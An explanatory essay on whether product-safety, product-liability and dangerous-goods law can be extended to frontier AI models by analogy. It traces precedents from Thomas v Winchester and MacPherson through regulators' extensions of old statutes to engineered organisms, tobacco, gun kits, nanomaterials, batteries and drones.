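# Applying product-safety and dangerous-goods law to frontier AI models by analogy

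## What does it mean to apply an existing safety law to an AI model by analogy?

Governments have laws for unsafe products, for poisonous and explosive substances, and for goods with both civilian and military uses. People who apply such a law to an AI model by analogy argue that the model resembles the things the law already covers in the way that gave lawmakers or judges their reason to act. They conclude that the model should come under the same rule or a new rule of the same design. Lawyers and officials make this argument mainly about frontier AI models, which are the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, although its developer did not build it for any one of those jobs.

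A frontier AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, a computer program repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using large amounts of text and other data, to improve the model's answers. Anyone who has the finished weights and knows the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use the weights) can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further. Most users never have the weights. Instead they have hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to the provider, whose computers run the model and return only the answers. The difference matters in law because much safety law developed around goods that pass from one holder to another. A company that sells hosted access keeps the model and can quickly change or withdraw it, whereas once a company publishes the weights, others can keep and copy them.

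### The laws in question

Product-safety law sets public rules on what firms may sell and when they must correct or withdraw a product. A regulator enforces these rules to prevent injuries. Some duties apply before sale, such as testing a product against a standard, and others apply after, such as recalling a heater that catches fire. The strictest form is approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, such as a medicine, until a regulator has accepted evidence about it.

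Product liability is a part of private law that lets someone hurt by a defective product sue the maker or seller for compensation. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) contrasts these individual lawsuits, which follow an injury, with safety regulation, in which a central public authority writes and enforces standards before harm occurs. The prospect of paying damages still affects how firms design products beforehand. Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, bases her case for liability partly on this deterrent effect and partly on the information about hidden risks that lawsuits bring to light.

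Dangerous-goods law classifies substances and articles by their hazards and sets duties for packing, labelling, transporting and storing each class. A hazard is a capacity to cause harm, while risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is in actual conditions. A drum of acid must therefore be labelled even if a careful driver makes a spill unlikely. Public authorities enforce these rules, often against carriers and warehouses as well as manufacturers, and the duties apply for as long as the goods exist and are moved around.

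These bodies of law overlap. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug before sale and a patient can still sue the manufacturer afterwards, and Sharkey wants the same pairing for AI. But the laws impose different duties on different people at different times, so a proposal to "treat AI like a dangerous product" is incomplete unless it specifies which law. It could mean a licence before release, a lawsuit after an accident, or handling rules for anyone who stores the weights.

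### Reading in, widening and copying

It also matters who extends the law. An agency or court reads a technology in when it treats the technology as already falling within a statute's scope definition, the words (such as "article", "substance" or "device") that decide what the statute covers. This is quick because it needs no new text, but a higher court may decide that the existing words don't cover the technology.

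A legislature widens a law when it amends the scope definition, for instance by adding software to a statutory list of products. The rest of the statute then applies to software too, including any provisions that its drafters wrote for physical products. A legislature copies a law when it passes a new one that borrows the old law's design and leaves the old law unchanged.

Dodds's 2020 blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* gives a simple example of copying an existing law's approach. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company that wants to make or import large amounts of a potentially hazardous substance must register it and supply data on its risks. The maxim is "no data no market", and the company must show that the substance is safe. Dodds imagines a parallel scheme for certain uses of AI, such as facial recognition and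 autonomous vehicles, which would not depend on calling an AI system a substance. Companies would register their systems, test them by agreed protocols and document their safety to a common standard.

Dodds presents the idea as a thought experiment and does not claim to have researched it in detail. REACH encourages companies to share test data largely to spare animals from repeated experiments. AI testing uses no animals, so Dodds gives another reason for sharing, which is to avoid needless collection of data for training and testing. A legislature is free to reuse a legal mechanism for a new purpose in this way, provided the new purpose is good enough by itself. A court that reads a technology into an old statute has far less room, because it is claiming to state what the law already is. When a legislature widens or copies a statute, the resemblance between the old goods and the new technology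 is an argument about what the law should be, and the statute's long success shows only that its design worked for the old goods.

### The form of the argument

Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, breaks legal analogy into five steps. First, a settled "source" case has features x, y and z. Second, a new "target" case has x and y, perhaps z, and a further feature q. Third, the law treats the source case in a certain way. Fourth, some principle explains that treatment. Fifth, because the target shares the features that matter under this principle, the law should treat it the same way.

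Sunstein regards the fourth step, finding the principle, as the crucial and hardest one. Any two things share countless features, and we need a principle to tell which ones matter. The principle also determines which differences matter, because a difference defeats the analogy only if it removes the reason for the old rule. *Legal Reasoning*, a teaching page from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose judges have held that a train is inherently dangerous and a wagon is not. A car is made of metal, like the train, but it has four wheels and is about as long as the wagon. These similarities don't help classify the car until someone gives a reason for regulating vehicles, such as that some are harder to control.

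Judges can agree on a modest principle that decides the case in front of them without having a complete philosophy of law, and often even when they disagree about the law's deep purposes. Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements."

Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) gives an earlier account, in which a judge sees a similarity between two cases, announces the rule of law inherent in the first, and applies it to the second. Levi was particularly interested in how this process changes the rule. Each application restates it, so after several cases it may cover things that the judges in the earliest cases had expressly excluded.

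Some legal philosophers doubt that analogy is a distinct kind of legal reasoning. Larry Alexander, in *Bad Beginnings*, calls analogical reasoning in law a fantasy, and calls some of its defenders mystics for holding that trained lawyers can directly grasp which similarities are relevant. Frederick Schauer and Barbara Spellman are more favourable in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (2017), where they argue that lawyers and judges perceive relevant similarities using categories acquired through legal knowledge and experience. That is a plausible description of a judge who has heard a hundred machinery cases. It gives less support to analogies about frontier models, because few judges have any experience with them. An advocate who compares a model to a drug or an explosive therefore has even more reason to state the principle behind the comparison openly.

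### From mislabelled poison to the motor car

The classic American example of extending a rule by analogy is a line of cases that began with a jar of poison in 1852 and ended with a car in 1916. Cardozo (1916) reviewed the whole line in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, writing for the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Levi used the same cases to show how a rule changes as courts apply it to new facts.

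The starting point was a rule called privity, under which a maker owed a duty of care only to the person who bought the product from him. The leading authority was *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case from 1842. A mail coach broke down and lamed its driver, who could not sue the contractor that had agreed with the postmaster-general to provide and maintain the coach. The judges feared that if he could sue, every passenger and passer-by could too, and the claims would have no limit.

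In a New York case ten years later, Winchester, a dealer in medicines, had labelled belladonna, a deadly poison, as extract of dandelion, a harmless medicine. He sold it to a druggist, who sold it to another druggist. Mary Ann Thomas's doctor prescribed her dandelion, and her husband bought some of the mislabelled belladonna from the second druggist. Mrs Thomas survived, and the jury awarded $800, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts in *Thomas v. Winchester, 1852*. On appeal, Judge Ruggles held in *Thomas v Winchester* that Winchester's duty did not depend on his contract. Death or great bodily harm was the "natural and almost inevitable consequence" of selling belladonna under that label, and the harm was likely to fall on a remote purchaser because Winchester had sold to a dealer, who would resell it rather than take it. Ruggles also limited the exception. If a man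 builds a wagon carelessly, and it overturns and injures a stranger who hired it from a later owner, the stranger cannot sue the builder.

Several features of the belladonna case might explain the result. The drug was harmful by nature. Selling it in that way was close to a crime, and one judge, Gardiner, agreed with the outcome only because a statute made it an offence to sell the drug without a label marking it as poison. The drug was also very likely to hurt someone other than the buyer. Much of the disagreement in later cases is over which of these features was the principle.

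*Loop v. Litchfield* (1870) concerned a flywheel on a circular saw. The makers had pointed out its defects to the buyer, who wanted a cheap one. He used it safely for five years before it flew apart and killed a neighbour who had taken over the machine. The dead man's representatives relied on the poison case and lost. The court described poison, gunpowder, a spring gun and a loaded rifle as things "in their nature calculated to do injury to mankind", but considered an iron wheel no more an instrument of danger than a carriage axle or a chair. It also explained the poison case on the ground that the sale was a crime. The argument therefore failed because the flywheel was not dangerous by nature and its sale was not a crime, although five years of safe use would have weakened the claim under any principle.

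Three years later, the boiler case, *Losee v. Clute*, gave the court a stronger reason to extend liability. Lott recorded evidence that the makers had built the boiler badly, of poor iron, and knew that a paper company would run it beside houses and shops in a village, where an explosion would probably destroy life and property. The boiler exploded after three months and damaged a neighbour's property. The neighbour lost, although he should have won if foreseeable danger to strangers had been the whole principle. The court thought the makers' carelessness too remote from the damage, and it refused the extension because the paper company had tested the boiler for itself and accepted it after the makers' mistake and before the injury.

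*Devlin v. Smith* (1882) extended the rule to a scaffold. A contractor built a ninety-foot scaffold for a painting firm, and one of the firm's painters fell from it and died. The contractor was liable, though he had no contract with the painter and a scaffold is not dangerous in the way gunpowder is, because he knew the firm's workmen would use it and a badly made scaffold would be a trap for them. Courts later extended the rule to bottles of aerated water, which held their contents under high pressure and could burst when the temperature changed suddenly.

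A later case involved a steam-heated hotel coffee urn that exploded, scalding two people and killing a third. The New York Appellate Division (1908) treated the number of people at risk as relevant, distinguishing a farm roller, which could injure only one person, from scaffolds and elevators, which could injure many. On further appeal, in *Statler v. George A. Ray Manufacturing Company*, Judge Hiscock accepted that a maker may be liable to strangers when careless construction, added to an appliance's inherent character, makes it imminently dangerous. Cardozo later cited the case as one in which the court had held the maker liable. The court had in fact reversed the judgment for the plaintiff, so the case is safer authority for the principle than for a finding of liability.

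Donald MacPherson was hurt when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it, though a reasonable inspection could have found the defect. Buick argued that the exception covered only poisons, explosives, weapons and similar things. Cardozo answered that the scaffold and urn cases had already extended it further. Under his rule, a product is a "thing of danger" if it is reasonably certain to put life and limb in peril when negligently made. If the maker also knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests, he must make it carefully, regardless of contract. The danger must be probable, because almost anything can possibly hurt someone if it is defective. Buick had designed the car to go fifty miles an hour, so a defective wheel would probably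 injure someone. It also knew that people other than the buyer would use the car, because it had given the car three seats and sold it to a dealer, who was almost certain not to drive it.

The cases that went the other way also shaped this rule. The requirement of probable danger is consistent with the result in the flywheel case, where, as Cardozo remarked, the risk can hardly have been imminent if the wheel lasted five years. The words about new tests account for the boiler case, where the buyer had tested the boiler. A court's refusal to extend a rule can be as informative as an extension, because it shows a difference that mattered.

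Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, and he had the stronger argument on resemblance. MacPherson's car was moving at eight miles an hour when the wheel gave way. A carriage with the same weak wheel would have been just as dangerous at that speed, and every court agreed that a carriage-maker owed strangers nothing. Ruggles had used a wagon as his example of what the exception did not cover. Cardozo compared the car to a railway engine instead, and that choice decided the case. He could defend it only by appealing to the underlying principle that a maker who can foresee injury to the users of his product must take care to avoid it. Bartlett also objected that if rules from the age of the stage coach no longer suited the motor car, the legislature should change them, not the courts.

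Sharkey treats *MacPherson* as a guide for AI, a case in which products law adapted to a technology that exposed the public to a new scale of danger. The case partly supports her, since it shows that judges can extend a safety rule a long way by analogy without waiting for a statute. But privity was a rule that judges had made and could remake, and Cardozo was not bound by a statutory definition of scope. An agency that wants to apply a statute about "substances" to an AI model does not have that freedom. The dispute in *MacPherson* was also over whom Buick had to protect, and no one doubted that a car was a manufactured article. Whether an AI model is a product is a separate question, on which American courts have had to start from other precedents.

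### Scope, test and remedy

Every safety law has a scope, a test of safety and a remedy. The scope is the things and people the law covers, the test is how someone decides whether a thing is safe enough, and the remedy is what happens when the thing fails, such as damages, a recall, a fine or a ban on sale. The New York cases changed only the scope. In 1916, as in 1852, the test was whether the defendant had taken reasonable care, which for Buick meant putting a wheel bought from a supplier through what Cardozo called "ordinary and simple tests". The remedy was still money for the injured person.

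About half a century later, American courts began to impose strict liability, which does not require proof that the defendant was careless. As Sharkey recounts, they reasoned that manufacturers were better placed to test their goods and could spread the losses through insurance or prices, and that an injured customer could seldom prove what had gone wrong on an assembly line. A car's power to kill bystanders had been a major reason for bringing cars within the duty, but it was not by itself a reason to drop the requirement of carelessness.

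A claimed resemblance between a frontier model and a regulated good therefore has to be true, and it also has to be clear whether it bears on the old rule's scope, its test of safety, or its remedy. If a model can injure large numbers of people who never dealt with its developer, it shares the feature that mattered in *MacPherson*, which is a respectable reason to bring developers within a safety law. But that resemblance does not help an inspector tell a sound model from an unsound one. The duty to inspect made sense for wheels because a competent wheelwright could tell good wood from bad.

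Remedies must be compared separately. Buick's supplier had delivered eighty thousand wheels before the accident. Damages compensated MacPherson but did nothing about any other weak wheel still on the road, whereas a regulator with recall powers could have ordered the whole batch returned. A recall is easier to carry out for a hosted model than for cars, because the provider can replace the one version that everybody uses. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, other people hold copies that the developer cannot retrieve, and a recall order against the developer would leave those copies running.

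## How have regulators justified extending old rules to new technologies?

Unlike Cardozo, regulators have to work with words that a legislature chose, often long before the technology existed. They have still classed the altered DNA of a salmon as a drug, a box of unassembled gun parts as a firearm, and a carbon nanotube as a chemical substance. Sometimes they argued that the new technology did the same job as the old one or was dangerous in the same way. They also appealed to the statute's purpose, to the idea that the law should treat all technologies alike, and to the need to stop firms from designing products to avoid the law.

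### Genetic engineering

By the early 1980s scientists could move genes between species, and companies wanted to sell the results, but no American statute dealt specifically with genetic engineering. In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the *Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology*, which divided the field among existing agencies under existing laws. The office reasoned that those laws were mostly adequate, and that using them would protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than new legislation could. The products were also too varied for a single statute, ranging from medicines to crops to industrial bacteria. The framework's guiding principle was technology neutrality, which meant that an agency should judge a product by its characteristics and use, whatever technique produced it.

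Extending workplace safety rules to biotechnology took almost no interpretation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) already required employers to keep recognised serious hazards away from their workers, and this general duty also covered hazards from engineered microbes. In *Biotechnology* (1986), OSHA concluded that the duty and its specific standards were enough without further regulation.

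The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over new chemical substances, which the Act defines by their molecular identity. EPA decided that living microbes were chemical substances, and it counted as new those that were "intergeneric", meaning that they combine genetic material from organisms of different genera. This definition was controversial because it left some altered organisms without review. It also fit poorly with the framework's principle of judging organisms by what they can do, since it depended on where their genes came from.

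In 1986, opponents sued before Judge Gesell to have the whole Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology declared illegal. The framework stayed in force, and three decades later officials were taking public comments on the White House's *Update to the Coordinated Framework*.

The Agriculture Department relied on laws against plant pests, such as the insects and fungi that damage crops. In 1987 its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) issued rules for engineered organisms that contained material from a plant pest. The rules covered most engineered crops, because developers commonly used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, to carry new genes into plant cells. Use of the bacterium gave APHIS jurisdiction, though it is a poor guide to whether the finished crop is dangerous. Developers could avoid the rules by changing their method. In 2011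 APHIS told Scotts, a lawn-products company, that the rules did not cover its herbicide-tolerant bluegrass, because Scotts had inserted the genes with a gene gun and used no plant-pest DNA.

By then, APHIS had been trying to revise the rules for years. It first announced a revision in 2004, published a proposal in 2008 and issued a final rule in May 2020, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (2024). The 2020 rule exempted several kinds of engineered plant, which developers could then sell without prior review. APHIS also kept its separate power over noxious weeds out of the new rule, so an engineered plant counted as a noxious weed only if its ordinary counterpart did, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture*.

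Farm and public-interest groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato vacated the rule. According to Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024), he found that APHIS had acted arbitrarily and capriciously, the standard American courts use for agency decisions that lack adequate reasons. The ruling therefore left in place the original extension of plant-pest law to engineered crops. APHIS (2024) confirmed that permits it had already issued remained valid. It then returned to its pre-2020 rules, under which its decision to regulate a crop can depend on whether *Agrobacterium* was used.

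The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied drug law to genetically engineered animals. According to dvm360, the FDA's statute counts as a drug anything other than food that is intended to change the structure or function of a human or animal body. Genetic engineers insert DNA to change how an animal grows or what it produces, so the FDA concluded, in guidance drafted in 2008 and finalized in 2009, that the inserted DNA was a new animal drug. It does not consider the animals themselves drugs. A developer has to show that the alteration is safe for the animal and for anyone who eats it, and that it does what the developer claims.

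The purpose of a genetic alteration determines which law applies. In its guidance on mosquitoes, the FDA explained that products intended to work as pesticides fall outside its authority over drugs, so the EPA regulates mosquitoes engineered to reduce the mosquito population.

A federal court in California considered the FDA's reading in a dispute over a fast-growing engineered salmon that the agency had approved in 2015. In 2019 the judge held that the drug provisions covered the alteration, but in 2020 he ruled that the FDA had not adequately assessed what would happen to wild salmon if the engineered fish escaped. A review designed for drugs had not prepared the agency well to assess a product that can escape and reproduce.

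Covington's *FDA Updates Its Approach to Genomic Alterations in Animals* (2024) reports that critics in farming also found the drug rules burdensome and ill-suited to animal agriculture, especially after the FDA extended its guidance to animals with edited genomes in 2017. In response, the agency adjusted its procedure but still classified the alterations as drugs. The FDA's *CVM GFI #187A Heritable Intentional Genomic Alterations in Animals* (2024) sets out an approach that varies with risk, and its *CVM GFI #187B Heritable Intentional Genomic Alterations in Animals* (2025) explains the approval process for alterations that go through it.

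### Tobacco as a drug

In 1996 the FDA applied the same definition to cigarettes. It found that nicotine affects the functions of the body by altering mood, causing addiction and controlling weight. It also found that manufacturers intended these effects, because the effects were widely known, consumers smoked to get them, and companies had designed cigarettes to deliver effective doses. The Department of Justice's *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* made the same finding central to the government's case. The FDA therefore considered nicotine a drug and a cigarette a device for delivering it.

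The FDA had strong policy reasons for regulating cigarettes. Tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, and 82% of adult smokers had smoked their first cigarette before they were 18. The FDA reasoned that preventing children from starting was the only way to reduce the deaths. Its rule banned sales to anyone under 18, required photo identification from buyers under 27, and restricted advertising. The agency said it could regulate cigarettes under either its drug or its device powers, and chose the device powers because they were more flexible.

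In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four for the tobacco manufacturers. They had argued that a product is a drug only if its maker claims some therapeutic benefit for it. Justice O'Connor assumed, without deciding, that cigarettes could meet the definition, but rejected the FDA's claim of authority over them because of what the rest of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act would then require.

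O'Connor argued that the Act requires the FDA to ensure that drugs and devices are safe and effective for their intended use. The FDA had itself found that tobacco products were unsafe and caused enormous numbers of deaths, and no directions on a packet could make smoking safe. If cigarettes were devices, they would therefore be misbranded, and the Act forbids the sale of misbranded devices. The FDA would have to ban cigarettes, which it had not proposed to do. But Congress had passed several laws about tobacco, on matters such as warning labels, on the assumption that companies would go on selling it. The FDA had also told Congress for decades that it had no power over tobacco. O'Connor added that Congress was unlikely to have handed over a decision of such "economic and political magnitude" without saying so.

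Justice Breyer, in dissent, replied that cigarettes fell within the Act's literal definition, that the Act's basic purpose was to protect public health, and that the FDA could choose a remedy short of a ban. His first two points are hard to rebut, but the third is weak because the agency wanted to regulate cigarettes under the Act without applying its safety test.

Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes that in 2009 Congress gave the FDA the authority that the Court had refused. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act created a separate chapter for tobacco products instead of simply adding cigarettes to the list of devices. It replaced the "safe and effective" test with whether a measure is appropriate for the protection of public health, and it barred the FDA from banning cigarettes outright. A legislature can fix a mismatch between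 a product and a test in this way, but this fix came thirteen years after the FDA's rule.

### Gun kits and the problem of evasion

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers to hold licences, keep records and check their customers' backgrounds, and manufacturers to mark guns with serial numbers. It defines "firearm" to include any weapon that will, "is designed to" or "may readily be converted to" expel a projectile by means of an explosive. It also covers the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. In 1968 hardly anyone could make a reliable gun at home. With 3D printing and tougher plastics, companies began selling kits of parts, and some argued that a kit was not a firearm and so needed no serial number or background check. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, but these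 attempts nearly always failed.

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule interpreting the Gun Control Act to cover kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun, along with some unfinished frames and receivers. Lower courts struck the rule down, but the US Supreme Court reversed them by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

Justice Gorsuch focused his opinion on Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. A person who had never seen the kit made a pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. Gorsuch argued that "weapon" names an artefact, a thing people identify by its intended function. Speakers often use such words for unfinished things, as when someone refers to a table that is still in its IKEA box. The statute also expressly includes starter guns, which normally fire blanks but which an unskilled person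 can convert to fire bullets in less than an hour. Gorsuch reasoned that if a starter gun counts as readily convertible, so does a kit that can be made into a pistol in half an hour.

He used similar reasoning for frames. One Polymer80 frame differed from a finished one mainly by some plastic tabs, which a novice could remove in minutes. ATF had also treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, and the plaintiffs conceded that they did not object to that practice.

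Justice Thomas's dissent made a good textual point. A 1938 statute had covered "any part or parts" of a weapon, but in 1968 Congress dropped those words and named only frames and receivers, which suggests that it meant to leave other parts alone. Gorsuch agreed that the 1968 Act was narrower than some other statutes, but replied that this did not show how far it went. The dissenters and plaintiffs also feared that the same logic would let the government treat an ordinary AR-15 receiver as a machine gun under the National Firearms Act. Gorsuch answered that the two Acts used different language to deal with different problems, so a reading of one did not carry over to the other.

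The holding is limited because the plaintiffs had claimed that the Act could never cover a kit or an unfinished frame, and the Court needed only one counterexample to reject that. Gorsuch compared the remaining difficulty to the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed. Some kits may be so incomplete, or so hard to finish, that nobody could fairly call them weapons. Justice Kavanaugh worried that honest sellers might not know whether the Act covered their products, but was somewhat reassured that most of the penalties apply only to people who know they are breaking the law. Justice Sotomayor thought that sellers could ask ATF to classify a product, and described the rule as a response to firms trying to circumvent the Act.

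Winning in court doesn't oblige an agency to keep its rule. Asked about the frame-or-receiver rule in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* (last updated in May 2026), ATF said it was still conducting legal reviews of its more technically difficult rules. It had not published a proposal to change the frame-or-receiver rule.

### Nanomaterials and batteries

The European Union's REACH regulation covers chemical substances, which it defines as chemical elements and their compounds. Nanomaterials consist of extremely small particles, and a nanoparticle of titanium dioxide is still titanium dioxide. The European Commission could therefore easily justify its view that REACH already covered nanomaterials.

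The tests did not work properly because particle size can change how a substance behaves in the body and the environment. A company could file information on the ordinary form of a substance and tell regulators little or nothing about the nano form. When EU member states voted for new requirements, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA, 2018) said these would fill a gap in its knowledge of which registered substances were on the market as nanomaterials, and in what quantities.

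Those requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018), which has applied since January 2020. The Commission repeated its earlier conclusion that REACH was the best framework for nanomaterials but needed more specific rules. Some of the changes show how closely the old tests depended on ordinary chemicals:

- Chemists measure how a substance divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol, to estimate whether it will build up in living things. This may not work for nanoparticles, so the Commission told companies to study how stably the particles disperse instead.
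- A standard test for genetic damage exposes bacteria to a substance. Some nanoparticles cannot get through a bacterium's cell wall, so a harmless result may mean only that nothing got in. In those cases companies must use mammalian cells or another recognised method.
- For small quantities, companies had tested acute toxicity by mouth. For nanoforms the Commission required inhalation tests unless human exposure was unlikely.

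Companies also have to describe particle size, shape and surface, and they cannot assume that two nanoforms are equally safe just because their molecules are similar. The definition of "substance" did not change. The Commission amended the technical annexes under a power in REACH, without needing a new law from the EU's legislature, but the new requirements still came six years after its 2012 review.

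The United Nations Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods keeps a list of dangerous goods, which governments and the international bodies for air and sea transport copy into binding rules. Lithium batteries can overheat and catch fire, and one burning battery can set off those packed beside it. The committee gave them their own entries in Class 9, the class for miscellaneous hazards, rather than putting them in an older category such as flammable solids. It later added separate entries for rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. It also devised tests based on the ways batteries fail in transit. Testers expose them to low pressure, heat, vibration and shock, short-circuit them, crush or strike them, and overcharge them or force them to discharge.

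Sodium-ion batteries followed in the 2023 edition of the UN's model rules. They work much as lithium-ion batteries do, and those that use an organic electrolyte share the fire hazard. An older entry already covered batteries "containing sodium", but the committee had written it for batteries that hold sodium metal, which reacts violently with water. A regulator going by the wording alone could easily have put the new batteries in the wrong category. The committee instead created new entries, applied most of the lithium tests, and reworded the old entry to refer to metallic sodium. Sodium-ion batteries can generally survive being drained to zero volts, which makes them safer, so the committee also relaxed the rules for those that a shipper has short-circuited and that meet certain other conditions.

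This widening succeeded partly because the committee revises its list every two years, so it could wait until it understood the hazard and then write the scope and the tests together. Few legislatures can amend a statute that often.

### Drones and software drivers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) fined Raphael Pirker $10,000 for recklessly flying a small powered glider over the University of Virginia in 2011 while filming the campus. An administrative judge dismissed the case, warning that the FAA's reading of the law would make a paper aeroplane an aircraft. In *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals from FAA penalties, reversed that decision. The statute defines an aircraft as "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air". That plainly includes a drone, and the board saw no exception for small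 or unmanned machines. It sent the case back to decide whether the flight had been reckless, and Pirker settled for $1,100. In 2012, Congress had barred the FAA from making new rules for hobbyists' model aircraft. A federal appeals court relied on that law in 2017 to strike down the FAA's registration requirement for hobby drones, but Congress restored the requirement later that year.

Google wanted to build cars with no steering wheel or pedals, and asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration how the federal safety standards would apply to them. The agency replied in a February 2016 letter that it would treat the self-driving system as the "driver", because no person in the car could drive it. It based this interpretation entirely on the function the system performed.

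In 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) agreed to treat Google's self-driving software as the "driver" under its safety standards, but this did not resolve every conflict with the existing rules. One standard required the brakes to be operated by a foot control, and NHTSA would not interpret that requirement away. It also noted that calling software the driver did not establish how to check whether the software could see a warning light or respond to it. Google would have to seek exemptions or new rules. In 2022, after public notice and comment, NHTSA changed its crash-protection standards to allow for vehicles without manual controls.

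### Which reasons held up

The argument from function worked best where the legislature had already defined its subject by function. Drones counted as aircraft because Congress had defined aircraft as things that fly. The argument fails when the definition specifies a mechanism. Bump stocks let someone fire a semi-automatic rifle almost as fast as a machine gun, with much the same effect on the people being shot at, and ATF had classed them as machine guns. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected this because the statute requires a machine gun to fire more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger", and with a bump stock the trigger still moves for every shot.

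Regulators had good grounds for extending old rules to nanomaterials and batteries because the hazards were similar, although they then had to find out how those hazards arose in the new products. APHIS had a weaker argument for regulating genetically engineered crops, since it treated the use of a plant pest in the laboratory as a proxy for danger in the field. This proxy let APHIS act quickly in 1987, but it also let companies avoid the rules once they could engineer crops without plant pests.

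The Court struck down the FDA's tobacco rule even though the purpose of the agency's statute was clearly to protect public health and smoking was the country's leading preventable cause of death. Most safety statutes have purposes that broad, so if courts accepted purpose alone as a justification, regulators could extend those statutes too far. In the gun case, the Court described the purposes of background checks and tracing but based its decision on the statute's text.

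Technology neutrality helps regulators rule out bad distinctions more than it helps them choose the right law. It supports giving an engineered drug the same review as any other drug, but it gives no reason to classify a microbe as a chemical substance. Both EPA and APHIS ended up with categories that depended on how scientists had made an organism.

The concern about evasion was persuasive for gun kits because a few minutes' work gave the buyer exactly the product that Congress had regulated. It would be much less persuasive for a new product that only competes with a regulated one. ATF has had less success with "stabilizing braces", which attach to a pistol and can let someone fire it from the shoulder like a short rifle. In 2023 it tried to bring many braced pistols under the rules for short-barrelled rifles. Several courts blocked or vacated that rule, and ATF's *Repeal* proposes to rescind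 it.

In these cases, it was usually easier to fit a new product under an old legal term than to apply the old duties to it. Extensions went smoothly when those duties also made sense for the new product. A gun kit, for example, can carry a serial number, and its seller can run a background check. When the duties did not make sense, someone had to write new ones, or, as with tobacco, the Supreme Court treated the poor fit as evidence that Congress had never meant to include the product.

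### *Loper Bright* and the major-questions doctrine

Many American extensions took place when judges deferred to agencies' interpretations of statutes. Under *Chevron* (1984), a court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if the judges would have read the words differently. That rule helped agencies apply old statutes to new technologies, because such statutes are nearly always silent or ambiguous about them.

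The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and can no longer defer to an agency just because the statute is ambiguous. Two qualifications matter for new technologies. Congress can still expressly leave a judgment to an agency, such as by telling it to define a term or set "reasonable" requirements, and a court then checks only that the agency has stayed within that grant and acted rationally. A court may also consider an agency's interpretation, and give it more weight if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since.

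The second qualification helped ATF, because Gorsuch cited *Loper Bright* when he relied on the agency's long practice of treating some unfinished frames as firearms. An agency that has just applied an old word to a new technology has no such practice to cite. The FDA would have been in an even weaker position with tobacco, because it had spent decades denying that it had the power to regulate it. Its drug theory for animal DNA has a longer history, but the FDA adopted it seventy years after Congress passed the statute in 1938, so the agency can't claim that it reflects what lawmakers understood at the time.

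The major-questions doctrine, which grew out of O'Connor's remark about economic and political magnitude, is a separate and stricter obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court named the doctrine and held that in extraordinary cases an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the text. EPA had relied on a seldom-used provision of the Clean Air Act to push the electricity industry away from coal. The Court considered the size and novelty of the power EPA claimed, and the fact that Congress had rejected similar schemes.

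An earlier climate case involved both the doctrine and the problem of ill-fitting tests. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), EPA had treated greenhouse gases as a pollutant that could trigger permit requirements under the Clean Air Act. The Act set the threshold at 100 or 250 tons a year, which is reasonable for soot but very low for carbon dioxide. Applied literally, it would have required permits for millions of buildings and businesses, so EPA raised it on its own authority to as much as 100,000 tons. The Court held that an agency could not rewrite the statute's numbers to make its own interpretation workable, and that the need to do so was a sign that the interpretation was wrong.

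OSHA met the same resistance in January 2022, when the Court blocked its rule that large employers require workers to be vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested weekly. The rule covered about 84 million people. Although the virus was a hazard in workplaces, the majority saw it as a general danger of daily life and found that OSHA's power over workplace safety did not clearly extend to it. OSHA had met almost no opposition in 1986, when it brought biotechnology laboratories under its general duty clause. Engineered microbes in a laboratory are a hazard of a particular job, and the policy added no new regulation.

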